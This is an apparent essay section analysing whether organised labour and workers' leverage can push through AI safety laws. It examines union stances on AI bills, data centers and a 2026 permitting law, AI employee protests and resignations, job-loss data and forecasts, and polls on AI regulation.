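Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, asked for more in September 2026, when she called on policymakers to put AI safety first and said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. She seems to be an exception. About a week earlier, 20 organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits of AI models. The signatories included consumer groups, child-safety campaigners and AI safety organizations, but no unions.

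### Safety laws with little union help

The clearest test of premise 5 is what unions did when legislators proposed rules for the most capable AI models. The table lists the main American proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes the three federal ones, each of which would also let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Outcome |
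|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Write safety plans, be able to shut models down, face liability for catastrophes | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Became law in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Governor signed it in December 2025 |
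| FRONTIER Act, federal | Undergo federal evaluations | Still a bill |
| MONITOR Act, federal | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Still a bill |
| SAFE AI Act, federal | Accept government evaluators inside the company, pay for unintended harm to outsiders | Still a draft |

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but it had put more work into two other bills, which restricted the use of AI to copy performers' voices and likenesses. Newsom signed both at the union's headquarters 12 days before he vetoed SB 1047. One union's endorsement evidently did not outweigh the opposition of much of the technology industry, and actors had no obvious way to punish Newsom for the veto.

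Unions were less visible in the campaigns for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored SB 53, and the best-known outside supporters of the RAISE Act were AI researchers. Both laws passed anyway, as the drug and car laws had, but they are fairly mild. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In that respect the law resembles the 2006 mine rescue rules, which the mining industry could accept. No major union appears to have made any of the three federal proposals a priority, although these include the kinds of rules that companies would fight hardest.

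Unions did more for AI safety when they were defending their own interests. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The AFL-CIO opposed the ban, which would have threatened workplace rules like California's and also blocked SB 53. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Republican governors and child-safety groups also fought the ban, so unions were only partly responsible, but the episode shows that workers can help prevent catastrophes while pursuing other goals.

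### Builders against office workers

Unions disagree most openly about data centers. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending would have been nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. In Northern Virginia, building them has let one branch of the electricians' union take on hundreds of apprentices.

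AI companies have formed an alliance with construction unions. In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI. In April the coalition announced a labor agreement to build a data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Michigan. Construction unions have also campaigned against moratoriums on data centers at the state and national levels.

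The teachers' union has its own ties to the industry. In 2025 it announced a $23 million academy, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train teachers in AI. Weingarten appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to halt data center construction, but Mills Rodrigo reports that her union does not support a national halt. The partnership evidently did not stop her from warning about extinction two months after that summer's debate, but it may still make the union less willing to support measures that would cost its partners a lot.

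Tyler Turner, who leads the Office and Professional Employees International Union, wants the labor movement to unite against data centers. A union official for Virginia electricians had argued in the New York Times that people who enjoy streaming films and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Turner replied in the Guardian that workers should oppose them because of the technology they make possible, so his objection is to AI itself rather than to their noise or water use. But a union of office workers has reason to object to AI over jobs alone, whether or not it worries about catastrophe. With its members divided, the AFL-CIO has been reluctant to side with the roughly 7 in 10 Americans who oppose an AI data center in their area.

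The workers who could most easily slow AI down are gaining the most from it. Electricians can delay a data center by striking, but office workers, who have more reason to resist AI, can't stop much that way. Mass job loss could make this problem worse. If AI replaced office staff first, their unions would lose members and money while construction unions kept growing, and organized labor could become friendlier to AI companies as it shrank. Construction unions' support might not outlast the building boom, but the data centers would already be running by then.

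### The fight over a permitting law

In late 2026 the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) forced unions to choose sides. The act speeds up permits for large projects such as power lines, pipelines and solar farms. It also narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits, and makes it harder for an administration to withdraw permits. Little of the text is about data centers, but *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building data centers. The act is meant to make data center developers pay for their own power, and it offers local governments technical advice.

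The House passed the permitting reform bill on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later.

In *Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers welcomes the jobs the bill would create for skilled workers. Most construction unions also supported the bill, but the electricians' national union had not endorsed it as of early October, according to Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026). Opponents included unions of nurses, teachers and public employees, Johnson (2026) reports in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*. The post, on a climate campaigner's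 blog, also reproduces letters from the West Coast dockworkers and the flight attendants.

The dockworkers' union (ILWU, 2026) objected to shorter environmental reviews and to data centers on public land. It also complained that courts could no longer halt a project solely because an agency had broken environmental review rules, as long as the agency was correcting the violation. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, wrote that voters distrusted AI companies and wanted a say over data centers. Both unions said they could accept some kind of permitting reform. Neither mentioned the possibility of AI causing a catastrophe.

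BAAJA could still affect AI safety. More electricity lets companies train and run more powerful models sooner. The act also weakens the National Environmental Policy Act, which once helped restrain another dangerous industry, by narrowing the reviews it requires. The 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling, which was based on that law, delayed nuclear licenses across the country. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) argues that BAAJA overrides the few levers that local, state and tribal authorities have over large technology companies. That is probably too strong, since states can still pass laws like SB 53. But lawsuits over permits were among the few ways for people without much money or technical knowledge to slow AI down.

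In the biggest recent fight over AI in Congress, unions with leverage used some of it to speed up AI. Premise 5 would be much harder to defend if every union had done so, but not all did. The fight suggests that workers use their power to protect their own income and communities, and that this helps AI safety only when those interests happen to align with it.

### More rights at work in Europe

European workers already have rights over AI that American unions are still fighting for. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), written by a lawyer for Swedish unions, explains how three EU laws fit together. The data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The AI Act treats most AI that performs employers' functions as high-risk, so its developers must manage risks and make human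 oversight possible. A directive on platform work, such as food delivery, gives workers a right to an explanation and a human review of automated decisions. Neither the AI Act nor the directive fully applies yet.

Courts and regulators have sometimes enforced the data protection law. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined two delivery companies about €2.5 million each, partly because riders could not properly understand or challenge how software assigned their work. In 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of decisions to cut off drivers was merely symbolic. A developer could satisfy an AI safety rule on human oversight in the same way, by paying someone to approve whatever the system does.

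The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of human control. European unions have mostly campaigned for a different measure, a directive on the software that manages workers. Europe therefore got binding rules on dangerous AI without unions making them a central demand, which is further evidence that such rules don't always need workers' pressure.

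Some international union bodies worry about AI companies' political power. LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions* includes a November 2026 announcement that the International Trade Union Confederation had added OpenAI to its list of corporations undermining democracy. That complaint is closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues than to a demand for safety tests.

### Could unions change their minds?

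Unions' priorities today are a poor guide to what they might demand after a serious accident. The AFL-CIO barely mentioned worker safety in its 1964 platform, but six years later it helped get the Occupational Safety and Health Act passed. The mine workers' leaders avoided the issue of black lung for a quarter-century before their members went on strike over it.

But those workers were themselves breathing the dust and losing fingers. Most union members now encounter AI as a threat to their jobs or a tool that monitors them, so they have less direct reason to care whether a model can provide information about biological weapons. A bad cyberattack on hospitals might change that for nurses. Researchers' warnings about events that have never happened probably won't move members as much, though Weingarten's speech suggests that such warnings can persuade a union's president.

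### Refusing to build it

Unlike electricians or nurses, the people who design and train AI models could refuse to build a dangerous one. Few of them belong to unions, but they have rare skills and know things about their companies' models that outsiders don't. They have used this power several times, with mixed results for safety.

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The following spring more than 4,000 employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter saying Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

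The victory didn't last. The Pentagon continued the program with other companies, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after employees occupied offices over Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google probably responded differently partly because more money was at stake. Maven was reportedly worth as little as $9 million at first, while Google shared a $1.2 billion contract for Nimbus with Amazon. A company can easily give up a small contract to keep its engineers happy, but a rule against releasing its best model would cost far more.

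OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023. On November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who fired him had lost their seats.

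The board's purpose was to put the nonprofit's mission of safe and widely beneficial AI ahead of profit. The employees therefore used their leverage to defeat the only body that could overrule the company's management on safety grounds. They may not have seen it that way, since many thought the board had acted recklessly and the directors had not publicly tied the firing to any particular danger. But the staff also had a lot of money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Those shares gave them much the same interest in growth as the company's investors.

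Other employees have pushed for safety directly. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, which several of those companies opposed. Newsom vetoed it. Earlier that year, former employees and journalists exposed OpenAI exit terms that threatened departing staff with losing their equity if they criticized the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. SB 53 later gave legal protection to some employees of AI developers when they report catastrophic risks. These protections may be the most durable gain connected with protests by AI staff, although they only help people give warnings and don't require anyone to act on them.

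### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) credits the resignation with largely starting that month's wave of warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the most advanced AI, and for more outside observers.

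Coxon's resignation clearly changed what people were talking about, but whether it changed what either company did is less clear. Amodei may have been planning the essay already, and a call for cooperation is not binding.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to an October report by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The company made no specific commitments, so his resignation probably mainly made outsiders trust its safety reports less.

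In an October 8 essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow. The essay has not so far led to anything on the scale of the 2023 OpenAI letter.

Safety researchers who resign may put little pressure on a reckless company, because it might not miss their work. Those who remain might also be more willing to approve risky releases. Engineers who make models more capable could slow the company much more by leaving, but they are less likely to answer a call addressed to people who prioritize safety.

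There is still a reasonable case for leaving. Safety staff make a company look responsible to customers, recruits and governments, so losing many of them at once could be embarrassing and expensive. People outside a company can also speak more freely and work for a regulator. Resignations seem most likely to help when they are public, involve many people, and reveal something outsiders didn't know, while quiet departures spread over time would probably make things worse.

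### Will AI companies keep needing their researchers?

AI companies' own staff also face the threat of losing their jobs to AI, perhaps sooner than other workers. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

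The figure for code makes the engineers sound more replaceable than they are. They increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. If nothing can go ahead without their review, a walkout could still stop almost everything. Each engineer may have gained leverage, as coal miners did when machines raised each miner's output. But the amount of code is only a rough measure of output, and 45 times as much code surely isn't worth 45 times as much.

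The share of research that Claude leads is more worrying for anyone who hopes that staff will refuse dangerous work. Suppose all the researchers walked out and Claude somehow kept going with the 26% it leads. In the earlier example of a strike, an employer in that position would be better off giving in if the strike would otherwise last more than 27 days. If the employer could keep 90% of its research going, it could wait 200 days. The share that Anthropic could keep going today must be lower than 26%, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. But the share Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and the same rise every six months would take it past 90% around the end of 2027. Progress might well be slower, particularly if the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

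AI researchers could therefore lose their leverage before most other workers do, and at the companies where it matters most. Before then, a few dozen people might direct nearly all the research at a company. They could stop that research by acting together, but they would probably be very rich and own a lot of company stock.

Automation would also reduce the number of people who could warn the public. Even an employee who is easy to replace can be a whistleblower if they have seen something and are willing to talk about it. But if AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees would know what the latest model had done in testing, and a legal right to report it would protect fewer people.

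## Will mass job loss come before dangerous AI?

AI companies may be able to do without many of their researchers fairly soon, but premise 1 is that mass unemployability among workers in general arrives before advanced AI. If dangerous AI came first, people would still have their leverage when it appeared.

| Order of events | What it means for leverage |
|---|---|
| Mass job loss first | People have lost much of their leverage by the time dangerous systems exist |
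| Dangerous AI first | People can press for rules on the first dangerous systems, but perhaps not on later and worse ones |
| Both at about the same time | Leverage shrinks while legislators are still writing the rules |
| Dangerous AI without mass job loss | People keep their leverage, so weak regulation must have other causes |

### The American job market in late 2026

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But the number of people with jobs also fell by about 120,000 over the year, and the share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If the adults who account for that decline were instead looking for work without success, unemployment would be about 5.1%, though some of them have probably retired.

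Unemployment figures leave out people who have given up looking for work, a group that would include most unemployable people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 328,000 "discouraged workers", who had looked for work in the past year but stopped because they believed no jobs were available for them. A broader group of 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not looking or could not start one. Even this broader group is only 2% of adults, and it includes people who are ill or caring for relatives.

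Employers are hiring and laying off relatively few people. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and hired 5.4 million. The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was at a record low in early November.

AI accounts for a small fraction of known layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. At September's pace, American employers lay off that many people about every four days. The monthly count also varies widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May and only 1,265 in October. In November they announced 75,321 cuts for all reasons, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), from the firm that collects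 the data. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) puts AI's share at 28%, or about 21,000. Insurers and makers of consumer products are now among the companies citing AI.

These counts can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. They record the reasons employers give, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out, and an executive may rather blame AI than admit to hiring too many people. But they omit vacancies that companies decide not to fill.

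A quarter of American workplaces use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. But a workplace counts as a user if it uses AI in any business function, so these figures don't measure how many workplaces could run without their staff.

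Labor share gives a better idea of how much the economy depends on workers overall. In American businesses outside farming, it was about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 happened before 2015, too early for today's AI to have caused it. Pay is also rising more slowly than prices, with average hourly earnings up 3.0% in the year to November and inflation at 3.8% in the year to October. Workers with strong bargaining power would probably not accept that for long, so their power may be weaker than low unemployment suggests.

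### Young people looking for their first job

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI language models could affect, and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

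Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

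In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI is the main cause. Using unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off. The rise matched the increase in interest rates. Once they accounted for interest rates, distinguishing the months before ChatGPT's release from those after it explained almost nothing more. They also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated in 2021 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates.

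Frank and colleagues are probably right that ChatGPT's release is a poor dividing line and that something else started the trouble. But their unemployment records end in October 2025 and their job histories in December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remained when they adjusted for each occupation's exposure to higher rates. Their shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), adds that young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't just a post-pandemic correction.

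That makes AI a likely cause of some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. The gap is smaller after accounting for education, and larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Other studies have mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on total employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI were hiring fewer people, especially for junior jobs.

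A hiring freeze can reduce workers' leverage without provoking conflict. Layoffs give a workforce something to strike over, and the people who lose their jobs have colleagues and sometimes a union, which graduates who are never hired lack. If AI keeps reducing hiring rather than causing layoffs, unions could shrink as their members retire, without any single event that makes people angry enough to resist.

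### Forecasts of much larger losses

None of these measured effects is close to mass unemployability, so the case for premise 1 rests on forecasts. In the best-known forecast, recounted by Lichtenberg, Amodei predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% by 2030, and possibly as early as 2026, with AI eliminating half of entry-level office jobs. The forecast runs to May 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 rules out only the early end of his range.

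Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has since suggested job losses might be smaller, because if AI does 90% of a job, everyone can do the remaining 10%. But each worker would then produce ten times as much, so employment would fall unless customers wanted ten times the output. It is easy to imagine demand growing that much for software, but not for tax returns.

Goldman Sachs expects smaller and later job losses. One of its economists estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, mostly during recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerical work fell during four recessions between the early 1980s and 2020 and did not recover between them. The bank doesn't expect a recession in 2027 and thinks AI will displace more workers in the years after that.

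Displaced workers may still be employable. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another Goldman analysis, in which workers aged 35 and older were hit hardest and finding a job took about five weeks longer. That is a serious loss for a family, but employers still wanted these people's work.

The forecast closest to mass unemployability is in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report the Senate HELP Committee minority staff prepared for Senator Bernie Sanders. It says AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, equal to about 59% of current employment.

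The staff got this figure by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate whether AI or other machines could do each of 15,638 tasks within ten years. The tasks came from a government database and covered 774 occupations. For each task, the model could answer that machines could not do it, could do it with a person involved, could do part of it, or could do all of it. The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones, and treated the result as the percentage of workers whom machines would replace. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. Customer service representatives scored 83%, for example, so the staff counted about 2.5 million of their jobs as lost. The total for all occupations was 97 million.

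This method uses GPT-4.1's estimates of what machines might be able to do, rather than of what employers are likely to do. It leaves out the cost of the machines, and the estimate of 89% for fast food workers depends on robots that few restaurants have. It also assumes that jobs disappear in proportion to tasks. If machines took over 40% of each nurse's work, a hospital might keep all its nurses and give patients more attention. The method doesn't account for new jobs either. The staff concede that their analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and describe it as one possible future. The analysis is weak evidence that mass unemployability is coming by 2035, and it provides almost no evidence about whether dangerous AI will come first.

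### Danger is ahead so far

AI's ability to attack computer systems has grown much faster than its effect on employment. The best models can now find and exploit weaknesses in software with little human help. Their general abilities are growing quickly too. Since 2024, the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every three months, or increased about sixteenfold a year, according to research that Frank and colleagues cite. Employment figures have not changed nearly that fast.

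A model that can work for longer without help is also likely to be better at breaking into a company's network, because that takes many steps. But being able to do longer tasks doesn't make a model dangerous in itself.

A model that is good at such cyberattacks plausibly counts as advanced AI, because criminals who obtained one without safeguards could attack many hospitals or power companies at once. So for cyberattacks, dangerous AI seems to have arrived while unemployment was about 4%, and premise 1 is probably already false. But skill at cyberattacks doesn't show whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon or could itself escape human control, so mass job loss could still come before those dangers.

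The present situation also poses a problem for the argument as a whole. Some AI models already seem dangerous, yet as of 2026 Congress has not passed a binding safety law for them. Mass unemployability isn't the reason, because American workers still have most of the leverage that comes from being needed.

### Why the two can come apart

One very capable AI system is enough to create a danger even if hardly anyone uses it, whereas mass job loss requires millions of employers to decide that AI is cheaper and more reliable than their current workers.

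Reliability matters much less to an attacker than to an employer. Suppose an AI system succeeds in one attack out of 100, and each attempt costs $100. An attacker who can afford to keep trying will pay an average of $10,000 per success. An accounting firm whose AI gets 99 out of 100 tax returns right may still have to pay people to check all of them, because nobody knows which one is wrong.

Many other things slow job loss without making AI safer. Laws require licensed people to prescribe drugs and sign off on buildings. Plumbing and nursing are physical work, so robots would have to become cheap and dexterous as well as intelligent. Firms also have to reorganize their work, which can take years after the technology is ready. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Lichtenberg quotes, compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat, the core task, is shrinking while the bun, the checking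 and supervising, is growing. The political writer Richard Hanania adds other reasons, including that managers like having people to give orders to and share the blame with.

These obstacles could matter less in a recession. A company that has put off reorganizing might do it quickly when its sales fall, so several years of delayed job losses could happen within a few months. AI could also replace many people without being especially dangerous. A cheap system that handles customer complaints acceptably might empty call centers around the world, yet be useless for designing a weapon.

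Job loss could still come before the worst dangers. The most likely route is probably a recession in the next few years, combined with slow progress on the most dangerous abilities. But AI models are improving within months, while the labor market has barely changed in four years. If AI speeds up its own development, the most capable systems may get even further ahead of what ordinary firms have learned to use.

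### If AI could do every job

Critics of Drago and Laine's essays on the intelligence curse have objected to the idea that mass unemployment would come before dangerous AI. Companies already employ people who could make chemical or biological weapons. An AI system able to do every job could do those people's jobs too, so it would already be dangerous. Work could disappear without AI becoming dangerous only if progress stopped at just the right point.

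The objection is correct about full automation, and Drago and Laine accept that AI capable of it would be dangerous. They don't assume that AI progress stops once people lose their jobs. They answer that if AI doesn't destroy humanity first, people will still have to live with increasingly powerful systems, and with governments and companies that no longer need them.

The objection doesn't apply to partial unemployability. AI could take over most office work and driving before it could do the work of an expert virologist. Some people would then lose their leverage before the most dangerous systems arrived, and a weaker form of premise 1 requires only that.

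But partial unemployability might not be enough to deprive people of most of their leverage. West Virginia's miners forced a safety law through after machines had replaced two thirds of them, and a jobless majority could still win elections even if its turnout were ten points lower. For people to lose that much leverage, AI would have to replace a large share of all workers, or those whose strikes do the most damage. The more of the economy AI has to take over first, the more likely it seems that it will already be dangerous by then.

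Smaller job losses could still matter if they left the government dependent on taxes from AI companies, which could happen well before most people were out of work. This seems the most plausible way for economic change to weaken regulation before the worst dangers arrive.

### When a safety law would have to pass

A safety law has to pass while people still have the leverage to demand it, and early enough to take effect before a dangerous AI system appears. Let *L* be the date when people lose that leverage, *D* the date when a dangerous system appears, and *t* the time needed after passage to write the rules and start enforcing them. The deadline for passing the law is *L* or *D* − *t*, whichever is earlier.

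Suppose the dangerous system will appear in 2032 and the rules will take two years to put in place after the law passes. The law must then pass by 2030. If job loss would end people's leverage in 2031, the deadline stays the same, even though the job loss comes before the danger. If it would end their leverage in 2028, the deadline moves forward by two years. Job loss can therefore prevent the law from passing in time only if it comes before the danger by more than the time the rules take, which makes premise 1 harder to satisfy than it first appears.

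OSHA's standards typically took seven years. If AI rules took as long, the law would need to have passed in 2025 for the rules to be ready for a system arriving in 2032.

It is probably too late for a law to prevent AI cyberattacks, so one passed now could only limit the damage. The next two years look important for later dangers. Goldman Sachs expects employment to stay close to its present level through 2027. The Congress elected in November 2026 sits from January 2027 to January 2029, so at least half its term will probably pass before AI displaces many people. It could pass a safety law while voters and workers still have most of their present power.

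Even if a law passes in time, its enforcement could weaken later, as happened with the 1970 workplace safety law. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the regulator secure funding and the power to update its standards without a new law each time.

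## Could mass job loss strengthen the demand for AI safety?

Congress has time to pass a safety law before AI displaces many people, but it may not feel much pressure to do so while few voters have lost anything to AI. Mass job loss would increase that pressure because, although people would have less leverage, they would have a strong reason to use what they had left. An accountant replaced by AI would have a grievance against a few famous companies, free time and a vote. Her former colleagues, worried about being next, would also have votes, and they would still have the leverage of a job.

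If job loss increased the demand for rules faster than it reduced people's leverage, it would make AI safety regulation more likely, contrary to the argument. But people would have to direct their anger at dangerous AI, and do so early enough.

### A public that already wants rules

Most Americans want tighter control of AI even without mass job loss. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

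Other polls have found similar results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. People seem to want moderate limits, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

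Unemployment was about 4% when these polls took place, so most of the demand for regulation can't come from people who have lost their jobs. Job loss could therefore do more to make existing supporters care than to win new ones. People can tell a pollster that something should be a priority without caring much about it, and Navigator Research found that Americans still rank AI below inflation and the economy. AI would move up the list if voters came to see it as the main reason the economy was bad. That would matter because, as Culpepper showed with corporate takeovers, business tends to win when voters aren't paying attention.

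Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). It won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the developments and that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. Towns with strong opposition are more likely to hold these votes, but 77% is not far above the roughly 7 in 10 Americans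 who oppose an AI data center in their area.

The voters' reasons were mostly local. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time" he knocked on a door. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and AI's effect on the economy. In Texas, many people resented the public money going to data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state about $3.3 billion, while rural residents were losing their schools. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, had called for an end to the exemption, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium on data centers.

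These campaigns show how quickly people can organize around a personal grievance. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025, and three months later it counted 833 (Fortune, 2026). In those three months, developers delayed or canceled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion. Losing a career is a far worse grievance than a higher electricity bill, and unemployed people can still vote in local referendums.

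But a government can address complaints about electricity bills without restraining AI. Within a month of the ballots, Congress passed the permitting law, which speeds up power projects and is meant to make data centers pay for their own electricity. If it works as intended, some opponents will have less to complain about, and AI companies will have more computing power.

### A ban on superintelligence

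In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law against dangerous AI. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced systems would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

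Sanders argued for the bill by warning that a superintelligent system might act independently of human control. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. It was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

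The official summary contains no measures to protect jobs. But AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks is also the most likely to replace office workers, so someone who cares only about keeping their job has a good reason to support the ban. Sanders has campaigned on both issues, and a year earlier his staff published the forecast of 97 million lost jobs. A politician like this could turn anger about jobs into support for safety rules, much as Abel turned the Steelworkers' discontent into support for the workplace safety law.

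### What people want when they hear about job losses

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings about job loss make people want more regulation. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none.

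Of the people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The warning raised that share by 6.7 points on average. The effect was 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but in Germany it was too small to distinguish from zero. The warning also raised Americans' support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies by 3.0 points. The optimistic statement raised it by almost as much (2.5 points), so the mention of AI may have mattered more than the threat to jobs.

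The warning did not make people more willing to sign a petition overall. Among people over 65, however, it raised the likelihood of choosing a petition for workers' protection by 7.7 points. That fits retirees' high level of political activity, but it is one result among many subgroups and could be chance. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the warning's effect on their policy views had disappeared.

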